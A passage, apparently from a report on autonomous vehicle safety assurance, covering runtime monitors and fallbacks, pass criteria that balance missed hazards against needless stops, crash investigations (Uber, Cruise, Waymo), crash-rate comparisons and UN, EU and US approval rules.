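At an angle of 5 degrees, the aircraft can be 11.4 metres off the centreline before the monitor has to act, but at 20 degrees the limit is 3.7 metres. The states within the limit form what *Certified Control* calls the recovery region, from which the backup can always keep the aircraft safe. This region is smaller than the safe region because an aircraft 14 metres from the centreline is still on the runway but may be impossible to keep there.

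The attraction is that nobody has to prove anything about the network. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) puts the point, the backup doesn't need to do the same job as the advanced controller. It only needs to be simple, verified and able to keep the system safe. In the taxiing example, the engineers have to prove several things about the monitor and its condition instead:

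- The backup stops the aircraft within the stated distance from every state in the recovery region. If a wet runway halves the braking to 1 m/s², the distance grows from 30 to 55 metres, and no position is safe at 20 degrees.
- The aircraft can't leave the recovery region between two checks, even if the network commands the sharpest possible turn. The formula above assumes a constant heading, so a real one would need a further margin for this.
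- The measured position and heading are as accurate as the condition assumes.
- A fault in the network, its computer or its power supply can't also disable the monitor, the switch or the brakes.

The accuracy of the measurements is usually the hardest to prove. If the monitor gets its position estimate from the network it is supposed to guard, a confident error by the network will also make the monitor wrong. Satellite navigation and a map of the runway would avoid this but would add another source that can fail. A second copy of the same monitor adds little protection against design errors because it has the same software faults. *GURU* reports that the nuclear industry uses diverse designs to address this.

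Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois try to limit the perception error instead. They use a "perception contract", a range within which the error must stay. They prove that the vehicle is safe if the error stays within this range, then estimate statistically how well a given network meets the contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they have done this for lane tracking and aircraft landing. The estimate can still miss rare failures, because it covers only the kinds of fog, rain and glare that went into it.

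None of these proofs limits how often the monitor switches needlessly. A monitor that stopped the aircraft whenever it strayed one metre from the centreline would satisfy all of them. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a switching rule trained to improve the timing, which consistently did better than a human-engineered rule in a flight simulator. This is evidence that hand-written rules can be improved, but it makes the switching rule a learned component, when that rule was supposed to be simple enough to verify. A compromise would be to let the learned rule switch early and keep the proven condition as the last resort.

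The US Air Force's ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, avoids most needless takeovers by acting late. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that a human pilot flies the aircraft, and a conventional monitor takes over only after the point where a pilot would already have pulled up. Acting this late leaves little margin for error, so the system needs an accurate model of the aircraft and the terrain.

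Cars lack some of these advantages. An aircraft's guard works with ground that doesn't move and runways with known edges, whereas a car's recovery region depends on what the cyclist beside it does next, and its guard needs learned perception to detect the cyclist. Stopping is nearly always a good backup for an aircraft on the ground, which is not true of a car on a motorway.

### When stopping is dangerous

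Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes to a stop at 4 m/s². If the driver behind takes two seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s², the rear car hits the front one at a relative speed of 4 m/s (about 14 km/h). If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², the rear car never comes closer than 14 metres. However, the gentler stop takes 100 metres instead of 50, so it is suitable when the front car has lost confidence in its map but dangerous when there may be an obstacle 60 metres ahead.

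The final position can also be dangerous. A stopped car may be just beyond a bend, on a level crossing or in front of a fire station. Moving to a better place is risky too, as when a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

Rules differ on where the car should stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed UN guidance. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot, and it prescribes neither. China's standard GB 44721:2026 is stricter. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a car whose driver fails to take over must try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, but may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

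Testers also need to decide whether a system's own limitations can excuse where it stops. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the "attainable" minimal risk condition, which takes the automated system's limitations as given, from the "expected" one, which does not. If a car stops in the middle lane of a motorway because it has no rear-facing sensor and can't change lanes, it has reached its attainable condition. The expected condition is the hard shoulder, because the traffic and the rest of the vehicle would have allowed the car to get there. The expected condition should decide whether the car passes, because a developer could make a test based on the attainable one easier by building a less capable car.

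Regulation No. 157 comes closer to the attainable version because it counts system failures among the circumstances that limit where a car can stop. But it requires cars that go faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

The risk also depends on how long the car stays stopped. If a stopped car has one chance in 100,000 of being hit in each minute, a 37-minute wait for a remote operator raises its risk to about one in 2,700. Under Regulation No. 157, the system switches off after the stop, the car can't move again without manual input, and the system can't be reactivated until the engine is restarted. These rules prevent a faulty car from driving off by itself, but they are designed for a car with someone in it. For an empty car, the test should continue until a remote helper or a recovery crew has cleared the road, and should check that the car doesn't resume with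 the same fault and stop again at the next junction.

### A pass criterion that limits both errors

Making a system more cautious reduces missed doubts and increases false ones. Suppose a real doubt situation arises once in 1,000 hours, and one in ten that the system misses ends in a crash. Suppose also that one needless stop in 10,000 ends in a crash. Three settings of the same system then compare as follows, in crashes per million hours:

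| Setting | Doubts missed | Needless stops | Crashes from missed doubts | Crashes from needless stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 1 per 10 hours | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Middle | 5% | 1 per 200 hours | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Bold | 20% | 1 per 1,000 hours | 20 | 0.1 | 20.1 |

The cautious setting misses the fewest dangers but causes twice as many crashes as the middle one. On quiet streets, where perhaps one needless stop in a million ends in a crash, its crash total falls to 1.1 and it becomes the safest setting. The limits should therefore differ between types of road.

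A limit on the total alone would let a developer reduce harm to one group by increasing harm to another. Most people harmed by a needless stop are probably in the vehicle behind, while a missed doubt may kill a pedestrian. Separate limits on needless stops and missed doubts prevent this. If the middle setting were the minimum on motorways, an assessor could require the system to miss no more than 5% of doubts and stop needlessly no more than once in 200 hours.

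Showing at 95% confidence that a car meets the first limit takes 59 independent doubt trials without a miss. For the second limit, 600 hours without a needless stop would be enough, but a car that averages one needless stop per 1,000 hours would fail that test 45% of the time. A fairer test runs for 2,000 hours and allows up to four needless stops. The same car passes it about 95% of the time, and a car exactly at the limit passes only 3% of the time.

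The assessor needs both doubt trials and ordinary driving, because a car that never stops would fail only the doubt trials, and one that always stops would pass them but fail the ordinary driving within minutes. A car could still pass both by crawling along at 15 km/h or not setting off, so the assessor also needs to require a minimum share of trips completed at normal speeds. The draft UN rules set a similar limit, though without a number, by banning unreasonable disruption of traffic. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that ordinary behaviour, such as slowing for traffic lights, does not violate this ban.

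The ordinary driving has to include things that look alarming but are harmless, such as steam from a manhole, a plastic bag or a wet road that reflects headlamps. Otherwise the car could meet the limit on false doubt merely because nothing alarming appeared. The developer should not know in advance which runs contain a real problem.

Assessors should also count against the system any crash that happens soon after a handover. A car travelling at 72 km/h that asks the driver to take over one second before an impact has detected that it was in doubt, but has left the driver only 20 metres in which to act. Regulation No. 157 addresses part of this problem by forbidding a system from deactivating or unreasonably changing its strategy when a collision has become difficult or impossible to avoid.

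## What accidents and deployed fleets show

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, alerted its human operator 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline based on the car's data.

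### A pedestrian crossing in Tempe

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
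| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; braking pause begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane; pause ends, alert sounds |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects and couldn't predict where any of them was going. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even when it did label someone a pedestrian, it assumed they wouldn't cross unless they were near a crosswalk, because the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

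At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any such braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. During the pause, the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. If a collision had become unavoidable by the end of the pause, the car was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually, without braking fully to reduce the force of the impact.

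Removing the pause alone would have helped only a little. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within the car's limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. The car could have stopped in time if it had braked at 4 m/s² when the label began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before impact. It was then about 72 metres away and would have needed 50 metres to stop. An unstable label is a measurable sign of doubt, and Uber could have made the car slow down in response. Whether that would have been practical depends on how often labels also changed for harmless objects.

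The only fallback was the operator, who was looking down for five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber had reduced its crews from two people to one the previous autumn. It had also disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

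Uber's system met neither requirement in Tempe, and the company could have foreseen the need for the missing tests. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber had left jaywalking out of its software even though it trained operators with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalkers.

Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation result is weak evidence of wider improvement, because the engineers already knew the scenario when they changed the software.

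### A pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of what followed. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other vehicle before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. The car slowed slightly before hitting her.

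The car then stopped, but its software classified the collision as a side impact. Its fallback for a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane, so it moved again with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (about six metres). Fox Business reports that Exponent found the car had failed to detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and miscalculated its own position.

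Cruise's failure was in the doubt protocol, because the fallback relied on a classification that nothing checked. A car that mistakes a side impact for a frontal one stays where it is and blocks a lane, but one that makes the opposite mistake may drive over someone. Because the second mistake is so much worse, the car should pull over only if it is nearly certain that nobody is underneath, by the same reasoning as Chow's rule for abstention.

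The missing test was foreseeable, though in a narrower sense than in Tempe. A tester could have placed a dummy under a stationary car, given the software a false side-impact signal and watched whether the car moved. That test didn't require engineers to foresee how someone might end up under the car, and it would be unfair to expect them to have listed a person being thrown from another car's bonnet.

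This account depends heavily on investigators whom Cruise paid. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed the company's conduct, had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, according to Smith (2024). Exponent's published analysis is redacted, according to Koopman (2024). Cruise's first reports were even less reliable. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but not that it had dragged her. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of this omission, as Cruise acknowledges.

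### Stopped school buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its red lights and stop arm. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Waymo after one of its robotaxis in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for the bus and then drive on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this fault.

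Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after the update and asked Waymo on 20 November to stop operating while children travel to and from school (Community Impact, 2025). In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, which meant another software update, and tested its cars with school buses in Austin. By 20 January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, according to Ekbatani (2026) in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

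One of these later violations had a different cause. In the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children on 12 January. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

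The original fault was a gap in scenario coverage, and one of the easiest to foresee, since the law requires drivers to stop for school buses and the buses run on a timetable. Uber's operators were already marking stopped school buses as events of interest in 2018. In January, the car responded appropriately to doubt, but the doubt protocol failed because the human assistant gave the wrong answer. Testing the protocol therefore has to include testing the assistants, for example by sending them recorded scenes with known answers among the real requests. Showing with 95% confidence that they are wrong less than 1% of the time would take at least 300 correct answers in a row. Waymo could also require a second person to confirm every "No", because a wrong "No" may lead to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" causes only a short wait.

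### Freeway construction zones

In June 2026, Waymo issued a recall concerning freeway driving, which it had recently added to its driverless service. Waymo's own chronology, filed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), begins in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

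Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It started updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

These gaps in coverage were again foreseeable, since the Phoenix closures had been planned in advance. The failures in May also show the danger of fixing only the version of a scenario that has already gone wrong, because improving the response to closed ramps did not prevent cars from driving between cones into a closed lane. The doubt protocol was also weak. The remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in a construction zone, so the earlier software either lacked this response or applied it too weakly.

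Thirteen failures occurred on only three days because many cars with the same software met similar conditions. If one car in a fleet makes a mistake, others in the same place are likely to make it too, which is less true of human drivers. An analyst who treated each car's pass through a construction zone as an independent trial would therefore overestimate what a clean record proves about the fleet's safety.

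Waymo presents such recalls as evidence that its safety process works, and its withdrawal from freeways before the fix was ready supports that view. Auto Connected Car News' *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026), however, lists earlier recalls over flooded roads, gates and chains, telephone poles and towed vehicles, and argues that Waymo has repeatedly discovered its blind spots only after incidents. Both readings fit the record. Waymo acted on these gaps after finding them, but a coverage requirement is meant to reveal such gaps earlier.

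### A blackout across San Francisco

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. During the power cut of 20 December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo (2025). So many asked for confirmation at once that requests piled up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to their depots in stages, Smart Cities Dive reports.

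At a city hearing summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials said that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. They said the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, which is difficult to resolve if the cars and their remote assistants treat each vehicle as independent.

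Scenario coverage was adequate for a single car at a dark junction, but the doubt protocol failed because it relied on a service that many cars needed at once. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during early deployment, according to IoT Insider. The fleet had since outgrown the protocol. Power cuts are common enough that the failure was foreseeable, and simulating a burst of requests could have revealed the problem.

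Waymo has since updated its cars to account for regional power cuts, but an earthquake could also damage roads and mobile networks. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

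These failures occurred at a company whose cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every large comparison so far. The latest peer-reviewed one appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares those in which someone reported an injury, an airbag deployed or police suspected a serious injury.

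The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. For other injury crashes, Human Progress reports reductions of 92% for those involving pedestrians, 82% for those involving cyclists and 93% for single-vehicle crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, summarises its independent comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The full paper, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026), was still a preprint in July 2026.

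| Source | Miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an injury | 96% (87–99%) |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Intersection crashes with an airbag deployment | 91% (76–98%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes a person would normally report to police | 68% (59–75%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% (85–99%) |
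| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Crashes with an airbag deployment | 82% (78–86%) |

The intervals in the last three rows are rough calculations from the published figures and allow only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The figures in the last two rows come from Waymo's website and have not been peer-reviewed.

Autonomous vehicles also had lower insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, their injury claims were 92% lower than those for human drivers, and 90% lower than those for human drivers of the latest vehicles, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

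The main difficulty in comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is counting the same kind of crash for both. Automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA until 2025, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the crash reports and kept only the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to make a similar judgement, and it classed 27% as definitely or possibly reportable. If the count of Waymo's driverless crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 60% instead of 68%. However, the human figures include only crashes that people actually reported, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage.

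Injury rates are also hard to compare because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless cars were empty when they crashed. In fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. When the driverless car was occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between the two rates. Empty cars affect comparisons of injuries much more than comparisons of crashes.

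Critics also question what the averages represent. Teoh and colleagues found reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, crashes were 4% more frequent than for human drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain part of the San Francisco result, and calls the human standard far too low. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same school bus as the Waymo car, so a car could do better than the drivers around it and still endanger children.

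There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads they have served. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, because even a record with no deaths would have to cover 275 million miles with unchanged software to be convincing. There is also little evidence about other companies, because they are not required to publish their mileage and only Waymo does.

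### How a good average can hide a missing scenario

Through the end of 2025, Waymo reported 544 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 663 expected crashes and 119 actual ones. The school-bus violations are not counted in the 119 because none ended in a collision. If one had injured a child, the total would have risen to 120 and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

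Running red lights, drunk driving and phone use are among the most common causes of injury on the road. A self-driving car that avoids them can have fewer injuries in total than human drivers, even if it handles a rarer situation worse than they do.

Averages also apply only to the roads where the company collected the data. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years Teoh and colleagues studied, and freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the company extended the operational design domain to freeways, the 68% reduction was therefore no evidence of how the cars would respond to a closed lane there.

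Automated and human-driven vehicles can differ in the kinds of crashes they have, which crash totals do not show. Jang found that in fairly severe rear-end crashes, automated cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human-driven vehicles, the two are equally common. Automated cars were also much more likely to be stationary in some other kinds of crash. In same-direction sideswipes, 65% were stationary at impact, compared with 6% of human-driven vehicles.

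Needless stops could contribute to both patterns, but Jang found no sign of this in the rear-end crashes. Automated cars in those crashes were stationary slightly less often than human-driven ones. The results are tentative because the language model that classified the crashes matched NHTSA's structured records on crash type in only 74% of cases.

### What incident evidence leaves out

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so accident reports can show how a system fails but not how often. The NTSB found that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. To calculate the probability of failure, the agency would also have needed to know how many jaywalkers the cars had met safely.

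Selection also makes missing tests look more obvious afterwards than they did before. A fairer standard is whether the developer had a written reason to expect the situation, such as a training exercise, a traffic law or a notice of planned roadworks. Tempe, the school buses and the Phoenix construction zones meet that standard. The case in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian is less clear, because the developer could have foreseen the general danger of moving a car after a collision but not the sequence of events.

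Most near misses do not appear in public records. Federal crash reports would not have revealed the school-bus problem, because there were no crashes. The public learned of its extent largely because Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Not every crosswalk or lane closure has similar cameras, so faults in other situations may be just as common but much less visible.

Even crash reports are incomplete because operators write the descriptions. Of 512 crashes for which the operator had named a police agency in a structured field, Jang found 237 whose written description never mentioned the police and which the language model classified as not worth reporting. Tow records can also mislead, because companies tow even barely damaged cars if they cannot resume driving by themselves.

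The most important missing number is how often the cars encountered rare scenarios. Waymo's 24 violations would mean a failure rate of 2.4% if its cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses, and 0.024% if they had met 100,000. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo is confident its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses, but evaluating that claim requires knowing how many stopped buses they met. Waymo should be able to count these encounters from the cars' recordings.

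Total mileage is a poor substitute for scenario coverage, particularly when the incidents and the miles come from different populations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, a little below the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, but warns against comparing the two directly. Its incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software anomalies, while its mileage covers only California.

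## What current rules require and who may grant exceptions

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 are the nearest thing to a worldwide minimum for automated driving. UNECE's vehicle standards forum voted for both on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, use credible test environments and keep monitoring their vehicles after deployment. They must also show, through simulation, track tests and road trials, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

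### A UN regulation without a coverage figure

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members approve types of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent members the formal notice on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. Until it does, it is legally a draft, and a member can give notice that it won't apply the regulation when it takes effect.

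GTR No. 26 belongs to a separate 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. It doesn't bind manufacturers in a country until that country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each member should start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give a written reason if it decides it can't.

The texts rely little on pass/fail tests, so a universal coverage figure would serve little purpose, and published summaries include none. The manufacturer argues in its safety case that its tests are sufficient for the ODD, and the approval authority accepts or rejects the argument.

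This leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they measure coverage. One company could count single values of the ODD's attributes, while another could count pairs of values, which takes many more tests. Both could truthfully report complete coverage, and an assessor who didn't ask what they had counted would miss the difference.

An assessor's power to look beyond the manufacturer's own tests may therefore matter more than the wording on coverage. In April 2026, SAE proposed that assessors could identify scenarios missing from the evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs. They could also vary the tested conditions, including at the boundary of the ODD or outside it. GlobalAutoRegs' record of the proposal gives no outcome. The proposal also limited this power. The assessor and manufacturer would have to agree on the test protocols, and the variations would have to be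 compatible with the manufacturer's test tools. If a simulator can't reproduce heavy smoke, the compatibility requirement could exclude the scenario that most needs testing.

A manufacturer has to convince only one approval authority. Switzerland asked whether the regulation's rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to those that receive another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. A manufacturer therefore has some reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment.

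Shared guidance would reduce such differences between authorities. However, the forum will not vote on the guidance document before March 2027, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), and the first approvals could come before the document does. Some countries wanted to finish it earlier, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations. China is leaving less open to interpretation. Its representative told the drafting group that the country's national rule builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

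The regulation's requirements for handling doubt were not settled until late in the process. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements among the final amendments of June.

The 1958 agreement also lets an authority provisionally approve a new technology that an existing regulation doesn't allow for. The approval is valid only in that authority's territory until a committee of the agreement's members authorises it.

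### European approval and voluntary standards

The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, is more specific. Its original text lists a minimum set of traffic scenarios, such as lane changes, turns and motorway entries, and each applies wherever it is relevant to the ODD. A manufacturer that departs from the listed parameters has to document its own metrics and assumptions. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

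The 2022 text also gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for bringing a system to market, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. No test fleet could demonstrate this figure before approval, because by the rule of three it would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars driving day and night. The figure is more useful as an overall limit that a manufacturer divides among scenario types, although the main weakness is still that the list may omit some types. Guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has separate appendices on scenario coverage and safety targets.

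A manufacturer can ask an EU member state for an exemption if its technology doesn't fit the existing rules. The European Commission's exemption guidelines require the manufacturer to describe tests that show at least an equivalent level of safety. The Commission then decides whether the member state may turn its provisional approval into an EU approval, and publishes the decision.

Companies can also follow voluntary standards such as UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products. It lists topics that a safety case has to address and calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving. Some items are compulsory, while a developer may omit others by giving a reason. In effect, the developer grants itself small waivers, and the assessor has to identify any that are unjustified.

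ISO 34502, published in 2022 for automated driving on limited-access highways, describes how to derive critical scenarios from three sources: disturbed perception, the behaviour of other traffic and vehicle control problems. In the bus example, these would be glare on the wet road, the pedestrian and poor grip. The method helps structure a list of scenarios, but it can't establish that the list is complete. ISO 34502 and ISO/PAS 34506, which covers simulators, can support a legal approval but don't replace its requirements.

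### American practice and the Zoox exemption

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal standard yet covers how well software drives. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026. By law, a standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms, as NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains. Its test procedures must also be objective and let a manufacturer make sure its vehicle complies.

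It is hard to make a test both objective and unpredictable. If NHTSA published fifty fixed scenarios, developers could tune their software to them. If it instead published the parameter ranges and drew the tests at random, the result would depend partly on luck. A car that fails one scenario in 1,000 would pass all of 300 random tests 74% of the time. Its manufacturer could reasonably object that the same car might pass one round of tests and fail the next. Allowing a stated number of failures in a larger sample would reduce this problem but not remove it.

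NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standards. Aletihad (2026) reports that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on remote assistance, behaviour after a crash and dealing with emergency crews. The Cruise and Waymo doubt protocols failed in these areas in San Francisco, but guidance does not require anyone to pass a test.

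NHTSA had no driving standard to waive for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox for two years from parts of eight standards covering defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impact, glazing and occupant protection. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It therefore waived no requirement for scenario coverage or fallback testing. A company that puts equally untested software into a car with ordinary controls needs no federal exemption.

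The process was fairly open. NHTSA (2026) published the application in March, invited comments until 10 April and promised to publish its reasons. It granted the exemption on the ground that the standards would otherwise prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The law's three other grounds are helping to develop a new safety feature, helping to develop a low-emission vehicle, and substantial economic hardship for a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply. The hardship ground doesn't itself involve a comparison of safety, but NHTSA must still find that any exemption is consistent with the public interest and the vehicle safety law. Applications for automated vehicles have typically relied on grounds other than hardship.

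NHTSA also attached conditions on how the vehicles operate, which it can change through "operational authorizations". It rightly argues that fixed terms suit this technology badly because a small, slow service may later grow into something quite different. But old test evidence stops applying when a service grows in this way, as Waymo's move onto freeways showed. NHTSA's description of the procedure includes public comment on the original application but mentions none when the agency later expands an authorization. The public might therefore see much less of the evidence for a larger service than for the first small one.

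Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Aletihad, and Morrison said that NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The requirement to report stops is stricter than the UN draft that SAE criticised in April. The reports may be needed soon, since Zoox had recently recalled its software over how it navigates heavy smoke, according to TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

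NHTSA handles exemptions for research and demonstration vehicles less publicly. It discusses the application with the company and sends its decision, with any conditions, in a letter. It exempted more than 460 imported automated vehicles this way between 2016 and 2025, and vehicles built in the United States have also been eligible since April 2025.

NHTSA is rewriting several standards so that vehicles without manual controls won't need equipment meant for a human driver, such as windscreen wipers. It expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. But the exemption also allowed NHTSA to impose conditions on Zoox's driving software. If the old standards change before the new driving standard is ready, the agency will lose that opportunity and depend more on crash reports, investigations and recalls. These have some effect. From June 2025 to July 2026, its discussions with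 companies about reported crashes and related matters contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls, all after the vehicles were on the road.

### Aviation, medicine and the EU AI Act

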